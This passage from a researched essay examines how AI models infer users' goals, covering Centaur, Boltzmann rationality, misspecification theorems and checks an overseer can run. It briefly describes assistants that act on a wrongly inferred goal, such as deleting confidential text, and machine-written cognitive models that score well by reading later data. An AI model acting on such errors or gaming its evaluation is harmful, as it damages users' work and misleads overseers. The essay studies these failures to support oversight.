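At 64% per choice against 57%, Centaur gives a person's actual sequence of ten choices more than three times the probability that the task-specific models do. The explicit model does worse in the third row, where a small change to the task left the fitted equation predicting little better than the 33% expected from guessing among three options, although people had no trouble with the change. Llama had no special training in predicting participants, yet on familiar tasks it came within one percentage point of the models psychologists had designed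 for those tasks.

The comparison put the explicit models at some disadvantage, because one set of parameters had to fit all participants, whereas psychologists usually fit a separate set to each. This is arguably the right test for an assistant, which has to interpret a new user before it has any data on them.

People are also partly unpredictable, which limits how well any model could predict them. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models on the same data, and on 38 of the tasks, the eight they compared most closely all scored between 58% and 60%. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur, which has 70 billion. They take this as a sign that the models are near the ceiling for these experiments and that most of the remaining error is noise. On 18 new experiments, the same eight models scored between 36% and 45%, and only three of the fourteen beat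 the best language model without this training. The advantage of learned models is therefore largest where they were trained on plenty of similar behaviour, and psychology experiments are not much like assistant tasks such as tidying up a report for a client.

### What Centaur's critics dispute

Most critics accept that Centaur predicts well but object to calling it a model of the mind. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) point out that a theory of memory rules out some patterns, such as memories that get easier to recall as time passes. Centaur's training method would have learned that pattern just as readily if the data had contained it. Binz and colleagues did show that the trained model is specific to people. In a set of economic games, it predicted human responses with 64% accuracy, compared with 35% for an artificial player with matched statistics. This result answers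 an objection to the trained model, but not the objection to its training method.

*Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers et al., 2025) adds that Centaur lacks even basic human limits and behaves implausibly when an experiment is changed in simple ways. O'Grady (2025) reports in *Science* that critics' examples include Centaur recalling far too many digits and reacting faster than any person could. A program that set memory capacity in an explicit line would recall too many digits only if that line were wrong, and a reader could find the error.

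A model that matches people's behaviour well may still not show how they produce it. In a task where some people plan two steps ahead and others repeat whatever was rewarded last time, Centaur reproduces the mixture of both types. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning in that task. An overseer would therefore have no line of code to check if she wanted to know which type the assistant took her for.

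A more practical objection concerns how Centaur behaves when it has to generate a series of choices without seeing what the person did. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a simple rule, that people repeat their last choice. If someone picks the left-hand slot machine 50 times and then the right-hand one 50 times, the rule is wrong only at the switch when given each previous choice. But if it had to generate the choices itself, it would keep picking the left-hand machine even after the other began to pay better.

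Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on a task in which one machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the rates swap after 50 turns. Centaur predicted the next choice better than plain Llama did, but when it ran by itself, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never changed machines. This result is weaker because the comparison was with a simulated learner rather than real participants. On a card-sorting test that Centaur had not seen in training, a model written for the test predicted people better than Centaur did and behaved more like them.

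The two groups disagree about a third task, in which people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur scored about as well as people when it ran alone (54.1 against 52.8) and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't explore more when it had more turns left. This matters for assistants that plan ahead, because they have to simulate several of the user's actions before seeing any of them. AssistanceZero's tree search does this during training, and a user model that predicts the first action very well could still badly mislead the search by the fifth.

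Centaur may also rely on shortcuts. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) describes a test on the four tasks that Centaur predicts best, with the instructions either removed or replaced by an instruction to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's real choices better than the task-specific models did, apparently by using patterns in the rest of the transcript. When everything except the choices was removed, it still outperformed those models on two of the four tasks.

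Oh and Gobet ran a similar test on their smaller models, using many more experiments. They kept the layout of each transcript but hid what the participant had seen and what feedback they had received. This removed 76% of what the models had gained from training and pushed them below chance, so the sequence of past choices can't explain most of their success. Centaur also did better with its full instructions. These results suggest that such models use both the task and the shortcuts, in proportions that vary from task to task and can't be determined from their output.

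### Why a helpful model may be a worse model of people

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compares models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a network trained to predict text into a helpful assistant. The comparison uses a new collection of experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In nearly every direct comparison, the version without post-training predicted people better. This gives developers a reason to hesitate before using their company's latest assistant, the natural choice, to estimate how people behave.

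Instruction-tuned and reasoning models predicted people slightly worse than the text predictors they were built from, by an average of 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations respectively. The gap has grown with each generation of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the underlying text predictors improved. It was widest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Post-training rewards correct answers, which people often don't give. This suggests choosing a model without post-training for a program like CLIPS, which uses a language model only to score how someone would phrase a command.

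The same study tested giving the model facts about the participant, such as age, education and questionnaire scores, which is a popular way to personalize predictions. This made almost no difference to predictions about individuals. An assistant that knows its user is a 35-year-old lawyer probably still needs to observe what she does. Post-training doesn't necessarily make predictions worse, however. Centaur, which was made by further training an existing model, beat that model by 0.28 standard deviations on experiments that weren't in its training data.

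### Can machine-written programs catch up?

In principle, an explicit program can predict people as well as a neural network does. Goodman and colleagues state a theorem that the simple formal language underlying Church can express any probability distribution that a computer can calculate. A neural network's predictions are one such distribution, so some program reproduces them exactly. But that program might contain billions of numbers, and an overseer needs one she can read.

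Binz and colleagues give an example of a very short program that describes people's choices fairly well. Participants chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, ranked by reliability, had rated them positively. The researchers showed the data to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and asked it to explain the choices. It suggested, among other things, that people count the positive ratings and, if the products tie, follow the more reliable expert. Written as a formula, this rule explained the choices better than the three strategies from the original study.

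The suggestion still fell far short of Centaur. It scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra adjustable numbers and on which lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5. So the researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the formula didn't. All of them were cases where someone had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. People were evidently weighing both considerations at once. The researchers therefore replaced the either-or rule with a weighted average, which can be written like this:

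$$\text{score} = w\left(r_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}r_2 + \tfrac{1}{4}r_3 + \tfrac{1}{8}r_4\right) + (1-w)\left(r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + r_4\right)$$

Here $r_1$ is 1 if the most reliable expert rated the product positively and 0 otherwise, and $r_2$ to $r_4$ record the other experts' ratings in descending order of reliability. The first bracket favours reliable experts, the second counts them all equally, and $w$ sets the balance. Suppose only the most reliable expert likes product A, while the second and third experts like product B. The either-or rule counts one vote for A and two for B and, with the noise setting at 1, gives B a 73% chance. With $w$ at one half, A scores 1 and B scores 1.375, and B's chance falls to 59%.

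The new formula scored 71.7, level with Centaur, and fits on one line. An overseer can see exactly what it assumes and argue about $w$. But it depended on people, who picked the promising explanation out of several, studied its failures and thought of the repair. They used Centaur to identify which failures were worth studying, because a choice that no model can predict may just be noise.

*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes more automated systems, in which language models write candidate models as code, usually in Python, and researchers run them and fit them to data from people or animals. By Oh and Gobet's account, the programs from one such system, GeCCo (Rmus et al., 2025), matched or beat both Centaur and the best handwritten models.

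A nonsensical program can still score well. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) warn that machine-written models sometimes predict a choice using information from later in the experiment. In Python, `data[-1]` means the last item in a list, so a program that looks one step back from the first turn will read the final turn without raising an error. Their system, DisCo, corrupts the later data and rejects any program whose earlier predictions change. It also rejects programs that look at the choice they are supposed to predict, and it periodically removes settings that duplicate each other, since nobody can interpret two settings that always move together.

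In each run, DisCo generated 200 candidates with a fairly small language model, Qwen2.5-32B. Kwon and colleagues tested the winning programs on new participants, using a score that is lower when a program fits better and has fewer adjustable numbers. On a planning task, DisCo's programs averaged between 221 and 241, depending on the model they started from, while the best handwritten baseline scored 255. They averaged 71 to 74 on a learning task, against a baseline of 76, and 52 to 56 on a memory task, against 62. These are solid improvements over textbook models, but Centaur had beaten such models too, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the gap with Centaur remains. Without the checks on structure, the programs tended to break rules about behaviour, and their fitted numbers were less consistently linked to separate psychological measures of the same people.

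*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, by LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), looks for programs that reproduce individual mistakes. In the puzzles, people see a few pairs of coloured grids, work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model proposed small edits to a program for the correct rule, and the system kept the edited programs that produced exactly that answer.

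Editing correct programs explained 49% of the 7,402 wrong attempts, with about three lines changed on average. The faulty programs were also simpler than the correct ones, by more than the editing method could account for. In one puzzle, the correct rule tries eight rotations and reflections to find the one that fits, but some people seem to have used a single fixed reflection. About 21% of the explained mistakes followed a rule that worked for some of the puzzle's examples, and nearly 2% followed a rule that worked for all of them, so those people had arguably made no mistake.

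These results count against treating human error as random slips, as the Boltzmann rule does. Many of the puzzle-solvers instead seem to have carried out a wrong rule correctly, and someone with a wrong rule will make the same mistake again. However, LeGris and colleagues had already filtered out responses that looked careless, which raises the share that rules can explain. The system was also given each wrong answer before writing a program for it, so it explained the mistakes after the fact and didn't predict them. Typically, two different programs explained the same mistake equally well.

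Short programs can match a large neural network, at least in a laboratory task with a few variables. Each program covers a single task, whereas Centaur covers 160. An office assistant would need many such programs, and enough records of people's behaviour to fit each one.

### Scripts in place of goals

All the programs for inferring intent described so far start from a goal and work out what someone with that goal would do. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that people often don't think about each other this way. A driver who sees a pedestrian step onto a crossing only needs to know what people do at crossings, not where the pedestrian is going. The paper's system, ROTE, represents a person as a Python script and leaves out goals.

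ROTE uses a language model to write many short programs that could have produced the first part of someone's behaviour. Each program names exactly one action for each situation. To allow for slips, ROTE gives that action a probability of $1-\varepsilon$ and divides $\varepsilon$ among the others. It then weights the programs by Bayes' rule. In a world with six possible actions and $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1 (an invented value), each correct prediction multiplies a program's weight by 0.9 and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.02. Two extra mistakes make a program about 2,000 times less probable than an otherwise equal rival. ROTE replaces unlikely programs with new ones and predicts the next action by a weighted vote among the best.

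The main test took place in a grid where characters can walk and carry coloured blocks. Jha and colleagues wrote ten scripts, such as walking left until reaching a wall and then right, or carrying a green block to a corner. They tested ROTE on characters controlled by these scripts and on ten people who acted them out. The table shows how often each method predicted a move correctly when forecasting about ten moves in a row.

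| Whose moves | ROTE | Language model asked directly | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters controlled by scripts | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| People acting out the scripts | 33% | 18% | 16% |

Jha and colleagues report that ROTE outperformed competing methods by up to 50%, across tests that included predicting the same character in a new layout. ROTE can reuse its programs in the new layout, so long forecasts also take little compute. The more accurate programs also tended to be shorter, which should make them easier to read.

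In the test with real people, though, random guessing among six actions would score about 17%, so the two rival systems did no better than chance and ROTE was wrong two times out of three. The language models in this test had between 8 and 16 billion parameters, and AutoToM scored zero with two of them. It did far better on other tests with GPT-4o, so its result here may be due more to the small models than to its reliance on goals. The test also suited ROTE, which looks for scripts, because the participants were following them.

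On average, ROTE predicted people's moves about as accurately as 25 other people did. It was more accurate than they were on some repetitive routines, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down, but much less accurate on tasks with a purpose, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. In a household simulator, where characters have errands and can't see everything, requiring ROTE to write strict step-by-step routines made its predictions considerably worse. Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may suit such situations better. Those are the situations in which an assistant most needs to know what someone is trying to achieve.

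Some scripts make their goal clear, such as one that tells a character to find the nearest green block and carry it to a corner. Often, though, the code doesn't show the purpose. Suppose two users are each deleting every paragraph of a report that has a reviewer's comment attached. The first wants the comments gone before the client sees the file, and doesn't know she can remove them without deleting the paragraphs. The second agrees with the reviewers that those paragraphs are redundant. The same short script predicts every edit either user makes. An assistant that followed it to finish the job would please the second user but delete text the first wants to keep.

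Jha and colleagues reply that if a belief is just a disposition to act in certain ways, then a program that captures how someone decides has captured what they believe, though they add that this needs testing. The two users do have different dispositions. If the assistant offered to remove the comments without changing the text, the first would accept and the second would carry on deleting. But their edits so far haven't shown this difference, so a script fitted to those edits can't capture it.

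## What happens to the estimate when the model of the user is wrong?

Every program for inferring intent gets something wrong about people, and one wrong number can change which goal comes out on top. In the example with two goals, where the user deleted a paragraph and typed "clean this up", β = 1 gave shortening a probability of 0.711. Suppose she is more erratic than that and β should be 0.25. The chance of the deletion under each goal is then:

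$$P(\text{delete} \mid A) = \frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1}+e^{-0.5}} = 0.378 \qquad P(\text{delete} \mid B) = \frac{e^{-0.25}}{e^{-0.25}+e^{-0.75}} = 0.622$$

With the words included, the posterior for shortening becomes:

$$P(B \mid \text{delete, words}) = \frac{0.6225 \times 0.2}{0.6225 \times 0.2 + 0.3775 \times 0.6} = 0.355$$

Reformatting is now the more likely intent, although the user did and said the same things. With these costs, the deletion multiplies the odds of shortening by $e^{2\beta}$, while her words divide them by 3 whatever β is. So β sets how much weight her action gets relative to her words, and the two cancel out when β is about 0.55.

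| Assumed β | Deletion multiplies the odds by | Probability of shortening | Edit with the lower expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.355 | Fix the formatting |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.475 | Fix the formatting |
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.711 | Fix the formatting |
| 2 | 54.6 | 0.948 | Cut text |

The last column uses the same costs as before. Only the highest β makes the assistant start cutting.

Setting β too high is usually worse than setting it too low. Suppose the user wants a shorter report, and her β is 0.25. She will start by reformatting a heading about 38% of the time. If she does and then says "clean this up", a program with the right β assigns a 17% probability to her wanting a shorter report, which is high enough for later evidence to change its conclusion, while a program that assumes β = 2 assigns only 0.6%.

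In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove that when someone makes a choice that isn't the best one for her, the likelihood of her true reward falls exponentially as β, the assumed level of rationality, rises. If she never makes mistakes, a β that is too low still leaves her true reward among the best explanations and only makes the program less sure. In their simulations, assuming β = 1 for people whose choices were much noisier led to clearly worse inferences, while underestimating β did less harm, and they advise erring on the low side.

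### A goal that isn't on the list

Now suppose the user was removing confidential material before sending the file to a client. The program doesn't include that goal, so it still reports 71% for shortening and 29% for reformatting. If she deletes three more paragraphs and the costs are the same each time, the odds of shortening reach $e^8/3$, or almost 1,000 to 1. The program now assigns a probability of 99.9% to a goal she doesn't have. It would also start to help with that goal, perhaps by cutting a wordy introduction and leaving the next confidential figure in place.

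A lower β only delays this. With β = 0.25, the four deletions bring shortening to 71%, and further deletions would take it higher.

Adding the missing goal does not fully correct the estimate. Suppose the added goal, removing confidential material, gets a prior of 10% and the other two goals get 45% each. Suppose also that someone with this goal is as likely to delete a paragraph or say "clean this up" as someone shortening the report. The probability of the added goal then levels off at 18%, however many paragraphs the user deletes, because each deletion is equally likely under both goals. To separate them, the program also needs data on which paragraphs are confidential.

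This weakness is still common. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), a framework for robots that help without being told to, notes that systems that infer goals still take as given the list of goals, the links between goals and actions, and the model of the person.

### Can behaviour alone reveal what someone wants?

An assistant might try to avoid these mistakes by assuming nothing about how rational its user is and learning that from her behaviour too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this can't work. They describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns the reward into actions and contains all her biases. Even an observer who knew what she would do in every possible situation couldn't tell which combination was the true one. A user who keeps deleting paragraphs might:

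- want a shorter report and be good at getting it
- want a longer report and reliably do the opposite of what would help
- want nothing in particular and simply be someone who deletes paragraphs.

The Boltzmann rule has the same ambiguity. Reversing the signs of β and every cost leaves every probability unchanged, because the formula depends only on the product of β and the cost.

Most people would rule out the stranger explanations because they seem contrived, but a preference for simplicity doesn't do this. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The perverse user takes only two extra minus signs to describe, and the user with no goals is about as simple as any explanation can be. A realistic account is probably longer, since it has to include details such as why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay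 for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. (They argue for this last step but don't prove it.)

Without assumptions about the planner (how the user chooses actions to pursue a reward), anything the assistant does could in principle turn out at least half as bad as the worst possible result, because some reward that fits the user's behaviour would make it so.

People nevertheless often agree when they infer each other's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, which people can't learn from observation alone. A positive β is one such assumption. Their theorem doesn't rule out inference by programs like CLIPS, but it does show that someone has to choose the assumptions, because a larger log of behaviour can't replace them. An overseer therefore has good reason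 to want them in writing.

### Which errors the Boltzmann rule tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which mistakes about people are harmless for an observer with unlimited data. Under their stricter standard, all possible ways of behaving must have the same ranking under the inferred reward as under the true one. A program that uses the Boltzmann rule meets this standard if its only mistake is the value of β. Under their looser standard, only the best behaviour must be the same, and the program meets it as long as the person's most frequent action in each situation is also the best one. A program that assumes people always act optimally fails both standards if that assumption is at all wrong.

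A wrong β changed the leading goal in the report example because the program had little evidence. With many actions to learn from, the leading goal can be right even when β is wrong. Suppose the user wants a shorter report, has a β of 0.25 and makes 100 edits with the same costs each time. About 62 will be deletions and 38 will be reformatting. Each deletion multiplies the odds of shortening by $e^{2\beta}$ and each reformatted heading divides them by the same amount, so the 24 extra deletions favor shortening for any positive β. The probability of shortening ends up above 99.99% whether the program assumes a β of 0.25 or 1. A wrong β mainly causes errors when the program has only a few actions to weigh against words or a prior, as an assistant usually does.

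*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the same tolerance in another way. A wrong β is equivalent to multiplying every reward by a constant, which leaves their order unchanged. The report program's costs are fixed in advance, so they can't be rescaled to make up for a wrong β.

Other mistakes are more serious. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes a discount rate, which is how much less a person values something because it comes later. Even a tiny mistake about this rate can produce a large error if the amounts are large enough. Suppose the user values anything one step away at 90% of its present worth. She is then indifferent to giving up 9 now for 10 at the next step, and to giving up 9,000 for 10,000. A program that assumes 91% calculates that the larger trade is worth 100 to her, so to explain her indifference it has to attribute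 to her an equally large dislike that she doesn't have.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures such errors on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all behaviour identically, to 1. It finds that if the program is even slightly wrong about the discount rate or about what actions do, the error cannot be guaranteed to stay below any threshold under 0.5, the level at which the two rewards are almost unrelated. If the person's behaviour can differ slightly from the model in any way, the same holds for any threshold under 1.

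That result arises partly because a user can be nearly indifferent between two options. Suppose a user chooses British spelling 50.1% of the time and American spelling 49.9%. A change of 0.2 percentage points in each figure would reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate's scale counts this as a complete reversal because it ignores how strong a preference is, but the user would hardly care. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it gives little indication of how often an assistant would make a mistake that matters.

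A list of goals also gives some protection against a wrong discount rate, provided the user's goal is on the list. Skalse and Abate note in their earlier paper that a wrong discount rate can be harmless if the person gets a reward from only one event. A goal that rewards only reaching an end point is close to this case.

### When a better model gives a better estimate

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a similar warning but are more hopeful. They show that in tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, any recorded data could have come from a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the program expects but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. This person deviates from the model at precisely the recorded actions, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely to happen with real people.

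They then prove that, under certain conditions, improving the model lowers a limit on the error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward, $\theta^*$ is the true one, and $D$ measures how far the model's predictions are from what the person does, averaged over the situations she encounters. The constant $c$ measures how sharply behaviour distinguishes one reward from another. If $c$ is 0.5, reducing $D$ from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the upper bound on the average squared error from 0.4 to 0.2.

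The main condition is roughly that making an option more rewarding never makes the person less likely to choose it. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate got better. Most behaviour probably meets this condition, but a user who makes more mistakes on documents that matter more to her would not. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

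For a wrong discount rate, they show that $D$ is at most proportional to the size of the mistake, but this limit can be very loose. With five possible actions, a maximum reward of 1, a true rate of 0.8 and an assumed rate of 0.9, it allows $D$ to be as high as 50. A model with an error that large would give the person's typical action a probability about $e^{50}$ times too low. The limit therefore guarantees that the error disappears as the mistake shrinks to zero, but it barely constrains the error from a mistake of ordinary size.

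Skalse and Abate's main objections are that Hong and colleagues assume one reward fits the data best, when several usually fit equally well, and that they measure errors by subtracting one set of reward numbers from another. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a lot but not what the person wants, while reversing a very weak preference barely changes the numbers. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

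Neither measure is ideal for an assistant. Reversing a weak preference does little harm, which favours subtracting the numbers, but subtraction also counts doubling them all as an error, and it should not. The objection about the limit's conditions matters more, because an overseer may be unable to tell whether they hold. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the limit when its conditions fail could draw disastrously wrong inferences without knowing it.

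Their experiments support the hopeful view. In three small gridworlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer point worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others cared too little about the future. The error in the inferred value of the distant goal grew gradually with the error in the model of the person.

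Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft on a pad. The program had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. Many players misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players, then tried a series of models of the player, ranging from a nearly perfect pilot to this imitation. The estimate of the pad's position improved as the model came closer to the imitation, with no sign that a small modelling error caused a very large mistake.

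This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from easy cases. Each task had one unknown number, and the true value was always among the possibilities considered. The tests show that a better model of how people fly can improve the estimate of where they want to land, but they don't show what happens to the estimate when someone wants to do something other than land.

### What the user could have done

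A program also makes assumptions about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

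Users of office software often don't know what it can do. Suppose someone wants to remove the reviewers' comments and knows only two options: deleting the paragraphs they are attached to (utility −3) or leaving the comments in (utility −6). With β = 1, she deletes the paragraphs 95% of the time. If the program assumes that she also knows a command for removing comments (utility −1), it gives her deleting the paragraphs a probability of only 12%. It will therefore treat the deletion as strong evidence that she doesn't want the comments removed.

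Freedman and colleagues tested mistakes of this kind in four simulated grids with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from one set of routes, while the robot assumed she had chosen from another set. The table shows the robot's regret, which is the reward it lost compared with a robot that knew her real options. There were 24 cases of each type.

| Did the person have the best route? | The robot's assumed set of routes | Average regret | Largest regret |
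|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Smaller than hers | 0.04 | – |
| Yes | Larger than hers | −0.04 | – |
| Yes | Partly overlapping with hers | −0.001 | 1.17 |
| No | Larger than hers | 0.228 | 1.64 |
| No | Partly overlapping with hers | 2.059 | 24.7 |

Typical regret was zero for every type, and negative figures mean the mistake happened to help. But a few cases in the last row were disastrous. If the person has only bad routes, she may pick the one with slightly less lava. A robot that wrongly assumes she turned down shorter and safer routes will infer that she prefers long routes through lava, when she was trying to avoid it.

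Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that people have many options, since this makes the case in the last row less likely. That seems sensible as protection against the worst cases, but the program assumed too many options for both the shopper and the user with the comments. In a separate test, the simulated person wrongly thought that every route had to end at the goal. The robot assumed a wider choice of routes and had a regret of 0.666.

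The record can also leave out what the person knew. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that doctors' decisions can look poor when the medical data omit something the doctors saw. Their method finds the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the decisions look optimal. An AI office assistant has the same problem when its user acts on what a client said in a phone call, if the assistant has no record of the call.

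People also change as they learn. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier methods that allowed for people's flaws assumed that the way people act stays fixed. On Monday, a user in her first week with a word processor may delete whole paragraphs to get rid of comments, and by Friday she may have learned to delete only the comments. If the program treats both days as equally good evidence, Monday's deletions will continue to bias its estimate of what she wants.

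### What the repairs cover

A program can, like CLIPS, spread probability over several values of β instead of fixing one. If the four values in the first table are equally likely, shortening has a probability of 58%. If the user then reformats a heading, this mixed behaviour lowers the probability that β is 2 from 25% to about 3%.

Ghosal and colleagues measured β in advance by asking people to pursue four practice goals the researchers had chosen, with five responses for each. In simulations, this worked about as well as knowing the true β, and a fitted β helped even when people had systematic biases. An office assistant could do something similar with sample documents, although few users would want to spend time on that.

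Both methods deal with random slips but don't correct a consistent mistake, because a user who deletes every commented paragraph looks highly rational under the wrong goal. A low β also delays help. *Robots That Take Initiative* warns that goal-inference systems act only once one goal is clearly more likely than the others, which can take too long when there are many possible goals.

Programmers can also model particular biases. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes methods that account for people's tendency to overvalue what is close at hand and for their attitudes to risk. It also cites a 2021 study by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, in which the wrong model of a bias led to large errors that shrank as the model improved. According to Hong and colleagues, the same study found that someone with a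 known bias can be easier to interpret than someone who acts perfectly. One possible reason is that a person who always picks the best option never shows how much better she thinks it is. But programmers can model only the biases that somebody has identified, and attempts to learn biases from data have run into practical difficulties.

When the assistant asks the user a question such as "Do you want it shorter, or just tidier?", it learns her answer and also knows which options she was choosing between. Ghosal and colleagues found that when people act very erratically, their choices between two options are more informative than their demonstrations, so questions may help most with users whose actions are hardest to interpret.

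If the user's goal is missing from the assistant's list, the question has to let her answer "neither". In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024), a language model adds goals to the list during a conversation. The system also removes goals that it considers unlikely, undesirable or unsafe, and a goal removed by mistake is missing again. Finding a missing goal can be hard even with an instruction to look for one. One prompt in Sikes and Sreedharan's tests of hidden goals stated that the robot's list was incomplete, but a real assistant would have to consider that possibility without being told. The user's answers aren't always reliable either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change what people say about their values.

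A program can also include a "none of these" hypothesis, which works well when the user does something that no listed goal explains. Suppose she blacks out a name, which someone with a listed goal would do 1% of the time and someone with an unlisted goal 10% of the time. If "none of these" starts at 10%, three blacked-out names raise it to 99%. But the hypothesis doesn't help with the four deleted paragraphs, because shortening explains them so well. Suppose a user with an unlisted goal is equally likely to delete or reformat, and says "clean this up" as often as someone shortening the report. The deletions then lower "none of these" from 10% to about 2%.

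Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, found both outcomes with real people. Their robot estimates β together with the goal and treats a low β for every goal as a sign that none fits. Twelve people guided its arm as it carried a cup of coffee. When they tried to keep the cup away from a laptop, which the robot could represent, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave it high confidence in the right goal. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which it could not represent, its confidence was low for every goal. But from another starting position, some movements that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that the goal was to avoid the laptop.

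In a second study, another 12 people corrected the robot by pushing its arm. The robot learned less from pushes it couldn't explain, but it still didn't work out what they meant. Learning less significantly reduced its errors when people were correcting something it didn't know about, and made no significant difference otherwise. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes, but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at understanding what they wanted.

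The remaining option is to act cautiously, which can limit the harm from any of these mistakes. The assistant can weigh how harmful each mistake would be, as in the report example, but that calculation relies on the estimate. After the user who is removing confidential material has made four deletions, the assistant would conclude from the same calculation that it should start cutting. To prevent this, it would need a rule that applies however confident it is, such as always asking before it deletes anything.

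No action is safe for every possible goal. If an assistant keeps deleted text in a report's file history, a user who only wanted to shorten the report can restore the text if she changes her mind. But if she deleted it because it was confidential, a client who receives the file could still see it.

### Learned assistants make assumptions too

An end-to-end learned assistant has no line of code that sets β, but its training may depend on one. RLHF usually uses the Boltzmann rule to infer a reward from raters' choices between two responses. Ghosal and colleagues note that such work often leaves β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. This would only rescale the reward if all raters were equally reliable. But raters differ in reliability, and a single β gives a tired rater's choice the same weight as a careful rater's.

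That assumption is at least visible in the training code. It is harder to state what the finished network assumes about its user. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to neural networks as well as programs, so a network that infers people's goals well must rely on some assumptions about what they want and how they make mistakes. It may have absorbed these from text, raters or both, without anyone having to write them down.

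Researchers can measure some of these errors from outside. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) had language models play participants in business experiments, with tasks such as deciding how much stock to order or forecasting demand. On average, the models came closer to the best answer than people did. They overreacted to news in stable markets and underreacted in unstable ones, as people do, but to a different degree. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that models overestimate people's rationality.

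Those comparisons were possible because each experiment had a known best answer and a record of what people chose. A request like "clean this up" may have neither. An overseer who doubts that β is 1 can change it to 0.25 in the program and see the estimate for shortening fall from 71% to 35%. A learned assistant may weigh the deletion against the words in a similar way, but it exposes no such number for her to change.

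## What can an overseer check in such a program, and do people manage it?

An overseer can correct a number in the program, but first she has to find out which numbers may be wrong. Statisticians who write probabilistic programs for other purposes, such as forecasting elections, have the same problem and have developed a series of checks for it. Most of these checks also work on a program that models a user.

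### Reading the goals and simulating users

The easiest check is to read the list of goals and their priors. The two-goal program for the report includes only reformatting and shortening, and gives them equal priors. An overseer will notice more if she first lists what people have meant by "clean this up" and then checks which of those meanings the program lacks.

Next she can run the program forwards, without any evidence, and look at the users it simulates. *Bayesian workflow* (Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, 2020) calls this a prior predictive check, and mentions an air pollution model that seemed reasonable until someone simulated data from it and got air denser than a black hole. In the report program with β = 1, a user who wants only to reformat deletes a paragraph 12% of the time. Over 50 edits with the same costs, this user would delete about six paragraphs, and fewer than one such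 user in 500 would delete none. Hardly anyone who only wants to reformat behaves like that. Raising β to 2 lowers the rate to about one deletion in 50 edits, but it would also make the assistant start cutting text in the earlier example.

If the developer has records of real users, an overseer can compare them with the simulated ones. The three-goal program implies that 9.6% of people who type "clean this up" also delete two paragraphs. Suppose 1,000 real requests with those words include 250 such deletions, when the program predicts about 96. The program is clearly wrong, and either of these changes would make it predict 250:

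- People who want a shorter report say "clean this up" 63% of the time, not 10%.
- People who want something else delete two paragraphs 22% of the time, not 5%.

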